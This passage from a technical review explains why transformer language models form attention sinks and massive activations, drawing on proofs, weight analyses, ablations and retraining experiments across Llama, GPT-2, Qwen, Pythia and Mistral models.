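Deeper models should need stronger sinks as well, since each layer mixes the tokens again. In the Llama 3.1 family, Barbero and colleagues counted heads whose sink score at BOS was above 0.8, a much stricter threshold than the usual 0.3. The last column follows from their figures:

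| | layers | heads per layer | heads with a strong sink | other heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 46% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78% | 28 |

The share of sink heads rises with model size, as predicted. However, the larger models also have more heads in each layer, and the number of heads without a strong sink never falls. Larger models may have more specialised heads, each of which is idle most of the time. The no-op argument would then explain the trend without assuming that models need to limit mixing.

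#### Does denser attention make tokens more alike?

The over-mixing argument assumes that spreading attention over more tokens makes their vectors more similar. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) show in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* that whether this happens depends on the matrix $W$ that turns a token's normalised vector into the head's contribution to the residual stream.

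Let $d$ be the difference between two tokens' normalised vectors. If $W$ tends to preserve the direction of $d$, so that $d^\top W d$ is positive on average, then each token's attention to itself reinforces their difference, and denser attention makes them more alike by averaging it out. If $W$ reverses $d$ strongly enough, each token's attention to itself cancels the difference, and denser attention makes the tokens less alike.

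In four language models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, about half of the heads met the condition under which denser attention makes tokens more similar, and few met the condition under which it makes them less similar. Replacing the real attention weights in Llama 3 8B with uniform ones made the tokens considerably more similar. This supports the assumption for a single attention step in trained models, though feed-forward blocks could still undo some of the effect over many layers.

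#### Separate roles for sinks and massive activations

If most heads gave BOS most of their attention and its value vector had a large norm, its content would overwhelm that of every other token. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that massive activations limit this mixing between the sink and ordinary tokens, while attention sinks limit mixing among the ordinary tokens.

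The paper reports that when the researchers fully suppressed massive activations, they could still recover the sinks by removing the sink token's value vector. We would expect this if massive activations support sinks mainly by keeping that value vector harmless, since the sink can work without them once the vector is gone. The account also explains why some changes to a model's design, including gates on the attention output, can remove massive activations but leave most of the sinks in place.

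### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that any softmax model that performs one simple task accurately must have a sink, however it was trained. Each input begins with a BOS token that has no content. The other tokens carry random numbers, and one of them, at a random position, is marked as a trigger. The model must output the average of the numbers after BOS, up to and including the trigger's, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

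The main theorem covers a model with one attention layer and one head. Choose any two small positive numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. There is then an error level $\eta$ such that every model whose worst error is at most $\eta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the inputs,

$$A_{t,\text{BOS}} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{at every position } t \text{ except the trigger.}$$

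For example, a sufficiently accurate model must put at least 99% of its attention on BOS at all these positions for at least 95% of inputs. The theorem doesn't state the accuracy required.

The proof starts with BOS, which attends only to itself. The head's output there is BOS's own value vector, so that vector must be nearly zero. Now suppose that at some position where the head should output zero, it gives substantial weight to an ordinary token. Adding tokens to a text can only lower an existing softmax weight, so the weight is at least as large in a very short text, where almost nothing can cancel the token's contribution. The token's value vector must therefore be nearly zero too.

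But a trigger might come next, and then the model has to include that token's content in the average. If two tokens with different content both had value vectors near zero, the model would produce nearly the same output for each, although the correct answers differ, and it would make a large error on at least one of them. Since the value vectors of ordinary tokens can't be zero, the model must give those tokens zero attention weight and attend to BOS instead.

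ReLU attention avoids the problem because its weights can all be zero. Ran-Milo constructed a ReLU model that solves the task exactly and never attends to BOS away from the trigger. In trained models given inputs of 16 tokens, softmax heads put almost all their attention on BOS wherever the output had to be zero, while ReLU heads put almost none on it. The proof also applies to any other attention mechanism whose weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount and never rise when another token is added to the text.

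#### How far the proof reaches

For models with several attention layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, Ran-Milo found a head that put almost no attention on BOS, although others had strong sinks.

The main theorem also requires a single head to output almost exactly zero. In a real model, two heads could cancel each other, or a later block could remove an unwanted contribution. The theorem's task builds in the need for a no-op. The proof shows that softmax heads with this need must use a sink, but we need evidence from real models, such as the apostrophe head, to know that language creates the need.

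Súkeník and colleagues point out another restriction. Ran-Milo's proof assumes that any pair of token vectors that occurs late in a text can also occur right after BOS. If the vectors include information about position, this may be false. Their own result allows for position. They consider a head that must output zero for some tokens and copy an earlier token for others, and they prove that the first group must attend entirely to BOS if three conditions hold:

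- BOS's value vector is zero.
- The head's outputs span as many dimensions as its inputs, so the head can't discard any direction.
- In each text, the input vectors are either linearly independent or all on the same side of some plane through the origin.

Vectors on the same side of a plane through the origin can't average to zero, so if all ordinary tokens lie on one side, a head can't bring its output to zero by attending only to them. Súkeník and colleagues checked this condition in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B. In the middle layers, every ordinary token they measured had a negative cosine similarity with BOS, so the tokens do lie on one side.

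### Why tokens don't just attend to themselves

A head can avoid mixing tokens without outputting zero if each token attends only to itself. The head then acts much like a feed-forward block. In the four-token example, this reduces the sum over paths from token 2 to token 4 to exactly zero, which is lower than with a sink. So over-mixing alone can't explain why models form sinks instead.

Súkeník and colleagues call this a diagonal pattern, because the weights lie along the diagonal of the attention matrix. They found it only rarely in trained models. The share of heads with at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal is 6% in GPT-2 medium, 9.5% in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B.

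They suggest that sinks are more common than diagonal patterns, in which each token attends to itself, because sinks need smaller weights. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, and for the matrix that combines queries and keys, this penalty amounts to the sum of its singular values. Suppose a text has $T$ tokens plus BOS, with all their vectors at right angles. The matrix needs only one direction to make every token attend to BOS, which gives a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{T+1}$. The diagonal pattern needs a separate direction for every token, which gives a penalty proportional to $T+1$. For 99 tokens plus BOS, the penalty for the diagonal pattern is ten times as large.

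The full comparison is less one-sided, because a token that attends to itself also receives an update. If that update is useful, a model with a sink needs extra feed-forward weights to produce it. Súkeník and colleagues trained single blocks on a version of the copying task to compare the total size of the weights each pattern needs. Beyond 100 tokens, this total grew almost in proportion to the length of the text for the diagonal pattern, but hardly grew for the sink. In a more general task, they could prove that the sink needs smaller weights only under certain conditions on how similar tokens differ.

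The weight-size argument therefore gives another reason to expect more sinks in models trained on longer texts. It also predicts a weaker preference for sinks over diagonal patterns if training doesn't penalise large weights. The no-op and over-mixing arguments don't imply this.

### Which predictions separate the accounts

All these accounts imply that a head has less need for a sink if it has another way to output nothing. The ReLU experiments confirm this on toy tasks, and researchers have tested it on real text by training language models with gates or without normalised attention.

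The accounts differ on the sink's value vector. The no-op argument requires it to be short or harmless. The limit in Barbero et al. depends only on how little weight the ordinary tokens receive, so a sink with a long value vector could also satisfy it. Fesser et al. note that adding the same long vector to every token would leave the differences between tokens unchanged. Gu et al. and Guo et al. both found short value vectors at the first token, which favours the no-op argument or the account in which massive activations keep the sink from mixing with other tokens.

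If sink heads are idle, removing them should also do little damage. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, found that removing heads with high BOS sink scores consistently had little effect, especially in deeper layers. But the result of such a test can depend heavily on the text, since the Llama 2 head that is idle on Wikipedia is useful on code. A high attention weight on the sink is only indirect evidence of idleness, so *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) also considers the length of a head's output vector.

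Comparing models that differ only in depth could provide a clearer test. More layers give tokens more chances to mix, so the over-mixing argument predicts stronger sinks in the deeper models. The no-op argument makes no such prediction, because whether a head has anything to add doesn't directly depend on the number of layers. The Llama 3.1 comparison doesn't provide this test, since the number of heads per layer also doubles from each model to the next.

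## Tracing and removing the mechanism inside trained models

Researchers can follow the first token's vector through a trained model, find the block where it becomes massive, and change or delete the parts that seem responsible. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the whole path from the first token to the sink in Llama-type models, in most detail for Llama 2 7B.

### How the first token's vector becomes massive

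The first token can attend only to itself, so each head's output for it is simply its own value vector. Added up over all heads, the attention block's output is

$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde h) = W_{VO}\,\tilde h, \qquad W_{VO} = \sum_{m} W_O^{(m)} W_V^{(m)}$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the token's vector after RMSNorm, the matrix $W_V^{(m)}$ produces the values of head $m$, and the matrix $W_O^{(m)}$ converts the head's output back to the width of the residual stream. Later tokens receive a mixture that depends on the text before them, but $W_{VO}$ is the same for every prompt. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this fixed map turns almost any first token's vector towards one direction, which they call the trigger direction.

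An early feed-forward block strongly amplifies whatever lies along that direction. In Llama-type models, a feed-forward block computes

$$F_{\text{ffn}}(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde h\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. For the first token in Llama 2 7B, it changes the numbers so little that we can ignore it. Each entry inside the brackets is then the product of two linear functions of $\tilde h$, which makes the output quadratic. For a channel $k$ with massive activations,

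$$F_{\text{ffn}}(\tilde h)_k \approx \tilde h^\top S_k \tilde h \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

The symmetric matrix $S_k$ depends only on the block's weights. One of its eigenvalues, $\lambda_k$, is far larger than the rest, and the matching unit eigenvector $s$ is the trigger direction.

Squaring makes the block very selective. A normalised vector in Llama 2 7B has length 64. The value of $(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$ is 1 on average for a vector in a random direction, 1,024 for one at 60 degrees to the trigger direction, and 4,096 for one exactly along the trigger direction.

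The massive channels all have nearly the same trigger direction, so they spike together, and the ratios between their values depend only on their eigenvalues. This explains why the two largest values in Llama 2 7B vary by the same percentage from text to text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that the matrices $S_k$ are exceptionally large only in the blocks that create or cancel massive activations, and only for the massive channels.

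The mechanism is similar for full stops and line breaks, because in many early heads they attend mostly to themselves. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace this to the tokens' starting vectors. These point in nearly the same direction as the learned scale applied after RMSNorm, so they are longer than other tokens' vectors after rescaling.

### Which weights do the amplifying

Mao and colleagues compared SiLU's input and output vectors for first tokens in six models, and concluded that ignoring SiLU is roughly accurate in only one of them, Llama 2 7B. In that model, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the similarity was 0.23, and the output's norm was only 16% of the input's. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had themselves noted that other models differ in the details.

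Mao and colleagues offer an alternative that doesn't need this approximation. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first token's input to the amplifying block has one outstanding channel, number 894, with a value of 8.8 in their example, while every other channel is below 2 in size. Suppose this channel has a large positive value $x$. For each intermediate unit $j$ of the block, let $g_j$ and $u_j$ be the weights that connect the channel to the unit through $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and let $w_j$ be the unit's column in $W_{\text{down}}$. As $x$ grows, the output approaches

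$$F_{\text{ffn}}(\tilde h) \approx x^2 \sum_{j:\,g_j>0} g_j u_j w_j$$

SiLU suppresses the units with negative $g_j$, but the output still grows with the square of the input, so the description of a quadratic amplifier still holds. In Llama 3.2 1B, a single unit dominates the sum, and its column is large only in the channels that become massive. In each of the other five models, two or three units with similar columns share this role.

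Mao and colleagues also tested the block on random vectors. Moving the largest value into channel 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into the other channels they tried did not.

They then overwrote this one value for the first token in ten ordinary sentences. Normally, the first token received an average of 89% of the attention in the next layer. When the value was set to −7.5 or below, its share fell to 46% and the massive activations disappeared. Uniform attention would give the first token 29% in a ten-token sentence, so some of the remaining 46% is not really a sink.

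But the first token's share stayed near 89% at every value down to −2.5, including zero. If a large positive value in this channel were the only trigger for massive activations, and massive activations were the only source of the sink, setting the channel to zero should have removed the sink. Either other channels can also trigger the amplifier, or the sink can survive without it. The experiment shows that a strongly negative value shuts the process down, but not that this channel alone controls it.

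In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that massive activations begin in a single layer in each model, layer 7 in Qwen3 4B. They attribute this to the layer's feed-forward block and the RMSNorm before it. The learned scale that follows RMSNorm is unusually large in some channels, and the first token's vector is concentrated in those channels, so it becomes much longer than the other tokens' vectors. Their tests suggest that the feed-forward block is the main source of the massive activations, while RMSNorm affects their size.

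This account is closer to the previous two than it appears. Multiplying by a learned scale and then by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying by one suitably adjusted matrix. Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold the scale into the feed-forward weights, whereas Shi and colleagues count it as part of RMSNorm. How much of the amplification is attributed to each part therefore depends partly on where the scale is counted.

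A single layer is also not enough for some models. Qwen2.5 7B acquires its massive activations in two feed-forward blocks, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found several stages in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B.

### Isolating a later token

The account of the amplifier comes directly from the weights. The claim that isolation steers the first token towards the trigger direction is less direct, because it rests largely on the observation that almost any token becomes massive in first position. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested it by isolating a different token. They took Wikipedia texts of 64 tokens without a BOS token and forced token 16 to put all its attention on itself in every layer:

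| Heads with a sink at token 16 | normal | isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | 15% |

The isolated token also developed massive activations, again more weakly in Mistral. The first token mostly kept its own sink, so the models with strong effects had two sinks.

Isolating token 16 only in layers 1 to 3 produced at least 90% of the full effect in every model, while isolating it only in middle or late layers had almost no effect. We would expect this if a token has to reach the trigger direction before the amplifying block. The early layer that matters varies by model. Isolating the token in layer 1 alone was nearly enough for Mistral and Pythia but had little effect in Llama 2 7B.

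Another possible explanation is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by position. The first token might attract attention because of its special rotation. To test this, Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position. The sink rate fell by less than three percentage points in three models and rose in the other two. They didn't change the queries, so this doesn't rule out every effect of RoPE.

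Mistral 7B's sink depends more on which token comes first than the other models' sinks do. With a BOS token in front, 98% of its heads had a sink at the first position, but without one only 3% did. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) reports a similar pattern in the residual stream. Without a BOS token, Mistral's massive activations sit on the first full stop, and adding one at the start moves them to the BOS token. So isolation helps to create sinks in all five models, but in Mistral it is far from sufficient.

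Kiya and colleagues think that isolation works because the attention output then contains only one value vector. To separate this effect from that of a token attending to itself, they gave the models sequences of one token repeated 64 times. Attention spread over many positions, yet massive activations appeared at all of them.

This result follows almost automatically from how the models work. If all tokens are the same and position affects only queries and keys, every token has the same value vector, so attention produces the same output at every position regardless of the attention weights. This holds at each layer, so every position has exactly the same vector as the first token. The test therefore adds little evidence about why the first token becomes massive.

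In these uniform sequences, no head had a sink at the first token, even though that token had a massive activation in at least some of the models. All the keys come from the same vector, so no token stands out. When Kiya and colleagues inserted one different token near the start, the sink rate at the first position rose to between 68% and 80% in the two Llama models, but hardly at all in Pythia. A massive activation can thus produce a strong sink only if most other tokens don't have massive activations too.

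### From a massive activation to a sink

RMSNorm reduces the massive vector to the same length as any other, but two or three channels still dominate it. If $C$ is the set of massive channels and $W_K^{(c)}$ is the column of the key matrix for channel $c$, then the key of a massive token is

$$k = W_K\tilde h \approx \sum_{c\in C} \tilde h_c\, W_K^{(c)}$$

In Llama 2 7B, only two of the 4,096 columns matter. The massive values also keep nearly constant ratios, so each head gives almost the same key to every massive token in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these keys usually vary along only one or two dimensions, out of 128 in a head.

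Because the sink token's key is fixed, training can easily align other tokens' queries with it. In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens are closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, and the softmax converts the difference in scores into a large attention weight. In other heads, the fixed key has no such advantage. Sun, Canziani and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional map of the queries and keys in one head of each kind. They made the map with t-SNE, which distorts distances, so it is weak evidence on its own. Gu's group provides better evidence by showing that the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries.

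The order of events mostly fits this path. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) found that the largest jump in massive activations came two layers before the largest jump in BOS attention in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia 410M, and at the same layer in Llama 3 8B. But when Kiya and colleagues moved Mistral's BOS token to position 16, the sink there formed before the massive activations. This result and the early sinks that Yang and Song saw in some Qwen3 prompts suggest that at least some sinks start by another path.

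#### Directions that barely affect the next word

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) had already traced Llama 2's sinks to the same early blocks by a different method. A language model's last matrix, the unembedding, turns a token's final vector into a score for every possible next token. Cancedda ranked directions in the residual stream by how strongly they affect these scores, as measured by the matrix's singular values. He then divided them into 20 equal bands and called the weakest band "dark".

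In Llama 2 13B, the feed-forward block of layer 4 adds a very long vector to the BOS token, almost all of it in the dark band. This vector can then persist through most of the model's layers with little direct effect on its predictions. In the last few layers, other blocks erase the vector and replace it with a prediction of the next token.

Cancedda tested the role of the dark band by filtering it out of the residual stream and measuring the loss, the average penalty for poor next-token predictions. On 405 English web texts, filtering after layer 4 raised the loss substantially. Two variants of the test showed which tokens were responsible:

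- Cancedda swapped the filtered part between different texts instead of deleting it. BOS has the same vector in every text, so this changed every token except BOS. The extra harm from losing the dark band disappeared.
- Filtering only the BOS token brought that harm back.

The dark band therefore matters mainly because it holds the BOS vector. As long as the dark band stayed in place, Cancedda could remove a quarter of all directions after a middle layer of the 13B model and loss rose only moderately, from 2.47 to 2.74.

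The generated text changed too. Given a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska, the 13B model produced strings such as "the E, the S, the E" when a filter removed part of the dark band after layer 4. It wrote a coherent passage about grizzly bears when a filter removed other directions but kept the dark band. Cancedda suggests that heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens. This would fit the no-op argument, but removing random directions also caused repetition, so repetition is not specific to losing the sink.

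Some later tokens in the same model also attract attention from many others. From about a third of the way through the network, their vectors lie increasingly in the dark band but are nearly orthogonal to the BOS vector. By contrast, the secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues found in Qwen models are nearly aligned with BOS. Cancedda leaves open whether the Llama 2 tokens are sinks of another kind.

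### A different circuit in GPT-2

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that GPT-2's attention sink depends on two features, both of which Llama lacks. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings before the first layer, and it adds a learned constant vector, the query bias, to every query in a head.

Write a query as $W_Q h_t + b_Q$, where $b_Q$ is the query bias, and a key as $W_K h_j + b_K$. Their dot product then includes the term

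$$\Delta_j = b_Q\cdot W_K h_j$$

This term depends on the token that receives attention but not on the token that gives it. If $\Delta_1$ is much larger than the others, every token attends most strongly to the first position, whatever its own content.

Ran-Milo and colleagues found that $\Delta_1$ is indeed much larger in most deep layers, and traced this to the first feed-forward block. The block turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations in a few channels. The later layers' key matrices and query biases combine to give those channels large weights, so the activations raise the first token's score.

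They tested each part on 300 short texts of prose, mathematics and code, all cut to 40 tokens. The figures are the average attention to the first position from tokens in the second half of the text, in layers 4 to 11:

| Change | attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.563 |
| set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| replace the vector for position 1 with that for position 2 | 0.017 |
| remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
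| set the first token's own content to zero | 0.561 |
| swap the processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| swap the unprocessed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| zero the key weights for the three massive channels | 0.367 |
| zero the key weights for three random channels | 0.563 |

In GPT-2, the position vector controls where the sink forms. When the first token receives the vector for position 2, the sink almost vanishes, even though the token still attends only to itself. Attending only to itself is therefore not enough to make a token a sink, although it was in several models with RoPE.

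The evidence for the query bias and the massive channels is weaker. Without any query bias, GPT-2 still gives the first position 0.251 of its attention in this test, compared with about 0.034 under uniform attention. Zeroing the key weights for the massive channels leaves about two thirds of the original attention on that position. The circuit contributes a large part of the sink, but something else in GPT-2 must also support it.

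Each part is dispensable. Llama models, for example, have sinks but no query bias, and other groups have found sinks in models without position encodings. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore conclude that no single mechanism produces sinks in all architectures, so a change that removes them from one model may not work in another.

Above the level of individual circuits, GPT-2 and Llama have a lot in common. In both, an early feed-forward block gives the first token a few enormous values, and later key matrices convert these into high attention scores. The models differ mainly in how they identify the first token. GPT-2 uses a position vector, while Llama relies on the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself.

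### Zero or average

In the simplest removal test, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that setting Llama 2's massive activations to zero breaks the model, but setting them to their averages hardly changes it. They changed the values once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the 7B and 13B models run as usual from there. They then measured perplexity on three text collections and accuracy on five question sets.

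The test with averages shows that the exact values of massive activations carry almost no information about the text. Because a constant works just as well, Sun, Chen and colleagues describe these activations as biases, which are fixed numbers that a network adds regardless of its input.

The breakdown at zero is harder to interpret because RMSNorm turns the removal of a few values into a change in all the others. In Llama 2 7B, the first token's vector has a length of about 2,970, but the part outside the massive channels has a length of only about 13. RMSNorm normally shrinks that remainder to almost nothing. Once the massive values are gone, it stretches the remainder to a length of 64, so the ordinary values reach the next block about 230 times larger. The later layers lose a constant input and receive one that did not occur in training. The model might fail because it has lost its sink,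 or because the first token now adds unwanted content to all the other tokens.

### Removing the block's output to BOS

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the source of the massive activation instead. In Llama 3 8B, they deleted what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the BOS token, and left every other token alone:

| | normal | output to BOS removed |
|---|---|---|
| length of the BOS vector | at least 100 times that of other tokens | within twice that of other tokens |
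| entropy | 0.02 bits | 0.4–0.5 bits |
| sink rate at BOS | 0.85–1.0 | 0 |

The complete loss of the sink is the best evidence that massive activations and sinks are linked in a trained model, because the change affected only one token and one block. The theorem partly predicts the rise in entropy, since an ordinary BOS vector can no longer dominate the other tokens.

Taken literally, however, 0.5 bits is still very low, since it means that one direction accounts for at least 89% of the total squared length. A BOS vector of ordinary length couldn't cause this, so other tokens would have to be massive or strongly aligned. Other graph captions in the paper call the entropy "normalized". If that also applies here, 0.5 would mean half the possible maximum, and the removal would have undone much more of the compression.

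Oh, Shin and Oh found that massive activations in Llama 3 8B first arise inside the feed-forward block of layer 2, one layer after the block that Queipo-de-Llano's group disabled. If both findings are right, disabling the earlier block may work by changing the vector that reaches the layer 2 block, so that it no longer points in the trigger direction.

#### Models with several stages

Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in stages, and removing any one stage only partly reduced the compression. To eliminate it, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to disable layers 0, 5, 6 and 7 in Pythia and layers 3 and 4 in Qwen2, counting from zero.

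In Pythia 410M, they also clipped the massive values at different limits instead of removing their source. As the limit fell, entropy rose and sinks generally weakened too, though less predictably.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge exceptions in which sinks persisted after compression had gone. In their list of contributions, they write that removal eliminates compression but only reduces sinks. The exceptions separate the two effects within trained models. Removing a single long vector can explain the loss of compression in those cases, but the surviving sinks must have another basis.

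### Sinks that survive

Li found clearer cases of survival. He fixed the three largest massive channels at zero or at their median for every token after every layer, using eight texts of 128 tokens:

| | attention to BOS, normal | channels fixed | loss, normal | channels fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

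Fixing three random channels instead raised the loss by at most 0.18.

Pythia and GPT-2 kept their sinks but still lost most of their ability to predict text, so losing the sink can't explain the damage in these models. The massive channels must affect prediction in some other way. Li changed the channels at every token, so that effect could arise at the BOS token or at ordinary tokens.

Li's figures for Llama suggest a general breakdown, although he calls the effect surgical because average attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed. The average entropy of the attention weights rose from 1.37 to 3.84 nats, close to the 3.88 that uniform attention over 128 tokens would give. The heads seem to have lost nearly all their selectivity, not just their sink. The loss of 14.1 is worse than the 11.8 that guessing at random from Llama 3's vocabulary would give. The removal by Queipo-de-Llano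 and colleagues is much better evidence about Llama's sink because it changed only the BOS token.

The sink's survival in GPT-2 also seems to conflict with the findings of Ran-Milo and colleagues, who weakened the model's sink by zeroing the key weights for three massive channels. Normalisation may explain the difference. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which is similar to RMSNorm but first subtracts the average across channels. Li removed the large values before this step, so normalisation scaled up the rest of the first token's vector, which could still produce a distinctive key. Ran-Milo's group left the vector unchanged and zeroed the key weights that used its largest values, so the remaining channels stayed small. Neither group tested this explanation.

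Li attributes the contrast between the models to their architecture, because Llama has RMSNorm and applies RoPE in full, while GPT-2 and Pythia have LayerNorm. That may be right, but Llama is the only model in the comparison with its architecture, and it is about twenty times larger than the larger of the other two, so differences in size or training could also matter.

Weakening a model's sinks doesn't have to hurt its performance. Shi and colleagues masked some of the channels with the largest RMSNorm scales before the attention blocks in a finetuned Qwen3 4B, which weakened its sinks without removing them. With no further training, the model's scores on five question sets rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points.

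### Why removal cannot show that every model needs a part

A model's weights adapt to each other during training. Once an early block produces a fixed massive vector, later heads can adjust their queries to its key, and other blocks can come to depend on it. Deleting the vector from the finished model leaves these adjustments in place, so the resulting failure shows only that these particular weights depend on it. A model trained without the vector might have learned other weights that did the same job.

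Setting the query bias to zero removes more than half of GPT-2's attention sink, so the trained model relies on that bias. But Llama models are trained without a query bias and still develop strong sinks. From the GPT-2 test alone, we might wrongly conclude that sinks require one.

Removing a part of the model may have no effect even if the model normally uses it, because another part may take over. In Qwen2 7B, two stages contribute to the compression, and when one is disabled, the other still produces some of it. Similarly, the sinks in Pythia and GPT-2 may normally depend partly on the massive channels, and may have survived when those channels were fixed because other channels were enough to maintain them.

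## Models trained from scratch with a changed design

A model trained from scratch without a particular part can adapt to its absence, unlike a finished model that has the part removed. If the new model predicts text equally well and still forms sinks, that part isn't necessary for sinks.

The same change can affect a finished model and a newly trained one very differently. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) tested Softpick, a variant of softmax whose weights needn't sum to one. When they replaced softmax with Softpick in a finished 1-billion-parameter Qwen model, attention on the eight most-attended tokens in each head fell by only 1.7%, because the first token already had the highest score for most queries. In a 340-million-parameter model trained with Softpick from the start, the first token had the highest score for fewer than 1% of queries, and attention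 on the eight most-attended tokens was 24 times lower than in a matching softmax model.

Retraining is expensive, so the test models are usually smaller than commercial ones or trained on less text. Another weakness is that a new design can change the learning rate at which training is stable. Comparing the changed model with the standard one is most informative when both predict text about equally well.

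### The first systematic tests

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, changing one choice at a time. Their standard model had a sink rate of 18.2% at the first token and a loss of 3.73. The sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. With a lower learning rate, it appeared later and stayed weaker, even when training ran longer. It disappeared when they cut the amount of distinct text but kept the number of steps the same.

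Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, strengthened sinks up to a point. The sink rate was 15.2% with no penalty, 18.2% with the usual penalty and 41.1% with five times the usual penalty. At fifty times, it was almost zero, but by then the model could barely predict text. Súkeník and colleagues' weight-size argument predicts weaker sinks without the penalty. Removing the penalty did lower the sink rate, but only by three percentage points, so weight decay can't be the main cause of sinks.

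The sink's position depends on the training data:

- When a random token replaced the first token of every training text, the first token's sink rate rose to 27.0%.
- When random tokens replaced the first two, the sink moved to the second token, which had a rate of 14.1% against 2.0% for the first.
- When the second or third position always held the same token, the sink moved there.

In a trained Llama model, isolating a token from the rest of the text is often enough to make it a sink. These results show that a sink can also form at a later token if training makes that position easier to use as one.

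#### A key with no token

Gu and colleagues also gave the model other places to put its attention. In one version they placed a learned token before every text. In others they gave each head its own learned key, value or both, which don't belong to any token:

| Addition | sink rate at the addition | sink rate at the first token | loss | massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 18.2% | 3.73 | yes |
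| learned token | 74.1% | 0% | 3.72 | yes, on the learned token |
| learned key and value | 72.8% | 0.04% | 3.72 | no |
| learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0% | 3.72 | no |
| learned value only | – | 17.5% | 3.73 | yes |

A learned token passes through the residual stream like any other, so the model still has to turn its vector into a suitable key in each head. A key built into the head needs no vector in the stream, which probably explains why massive activations disappeared in the versions with such keys, even though the heads put more attention on the added key than they had put on the first token.

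The added key's fixed value also matters. When Gu and colleagues changed it from zero to a vector of length 20, the key's sink rate dropped from 73.3% to 1.5% and the first token's rose to 25.9%, while the loss hardly changed. Heads therefore tend to use a sink that adds little to their output, as the no-op argument predicts.

#### Attention without a fixed total

Gu and colleagues tested the softmax constraint directly by passing each attention score through a sigmoid function, which gives a weight between 0 and 1 regardless of the other scores. A head can then give every token a weight near zero. The sink rate fell to 0.4%, and the loss improved slightly to 3.70. To measure the sink rate, they rescaled the weights to sum to one, since the threshold of 0.3 would otherwise mean something different.

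Making the sigmoid weights sum to one during training as well raised the sink rate to 30.2%. The sinks here thus depend on the fixed total rather than on the exponential function in softmax. In models with 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention without a fixed total likewise reduced the sink rate, from 45.1% to 2.5%, and prevented massive activations, but the loss was slightly worse, at 3.10 instead of 3.07.

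### Sinks without massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran similar tests on Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters. They give the training budget as 100 billion tokens, although the settings they list, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, come to only 10 billion. Their main results separate sinks from massive activations:

| Design | perplexity | sink ratio | largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
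| standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| the same, with QKNorm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| gate on each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

The extra normalisation rescales a block's output before adding it to the residual stream, so an early block can no longer add thousands to one channel in a single step. The QKNorm version keeps this output rescaling but normalises only the queries and keys on the input side. DynamicTanh passes each value separately through an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends, so one huge value can't shrink all the others as it can with RMSNorm.

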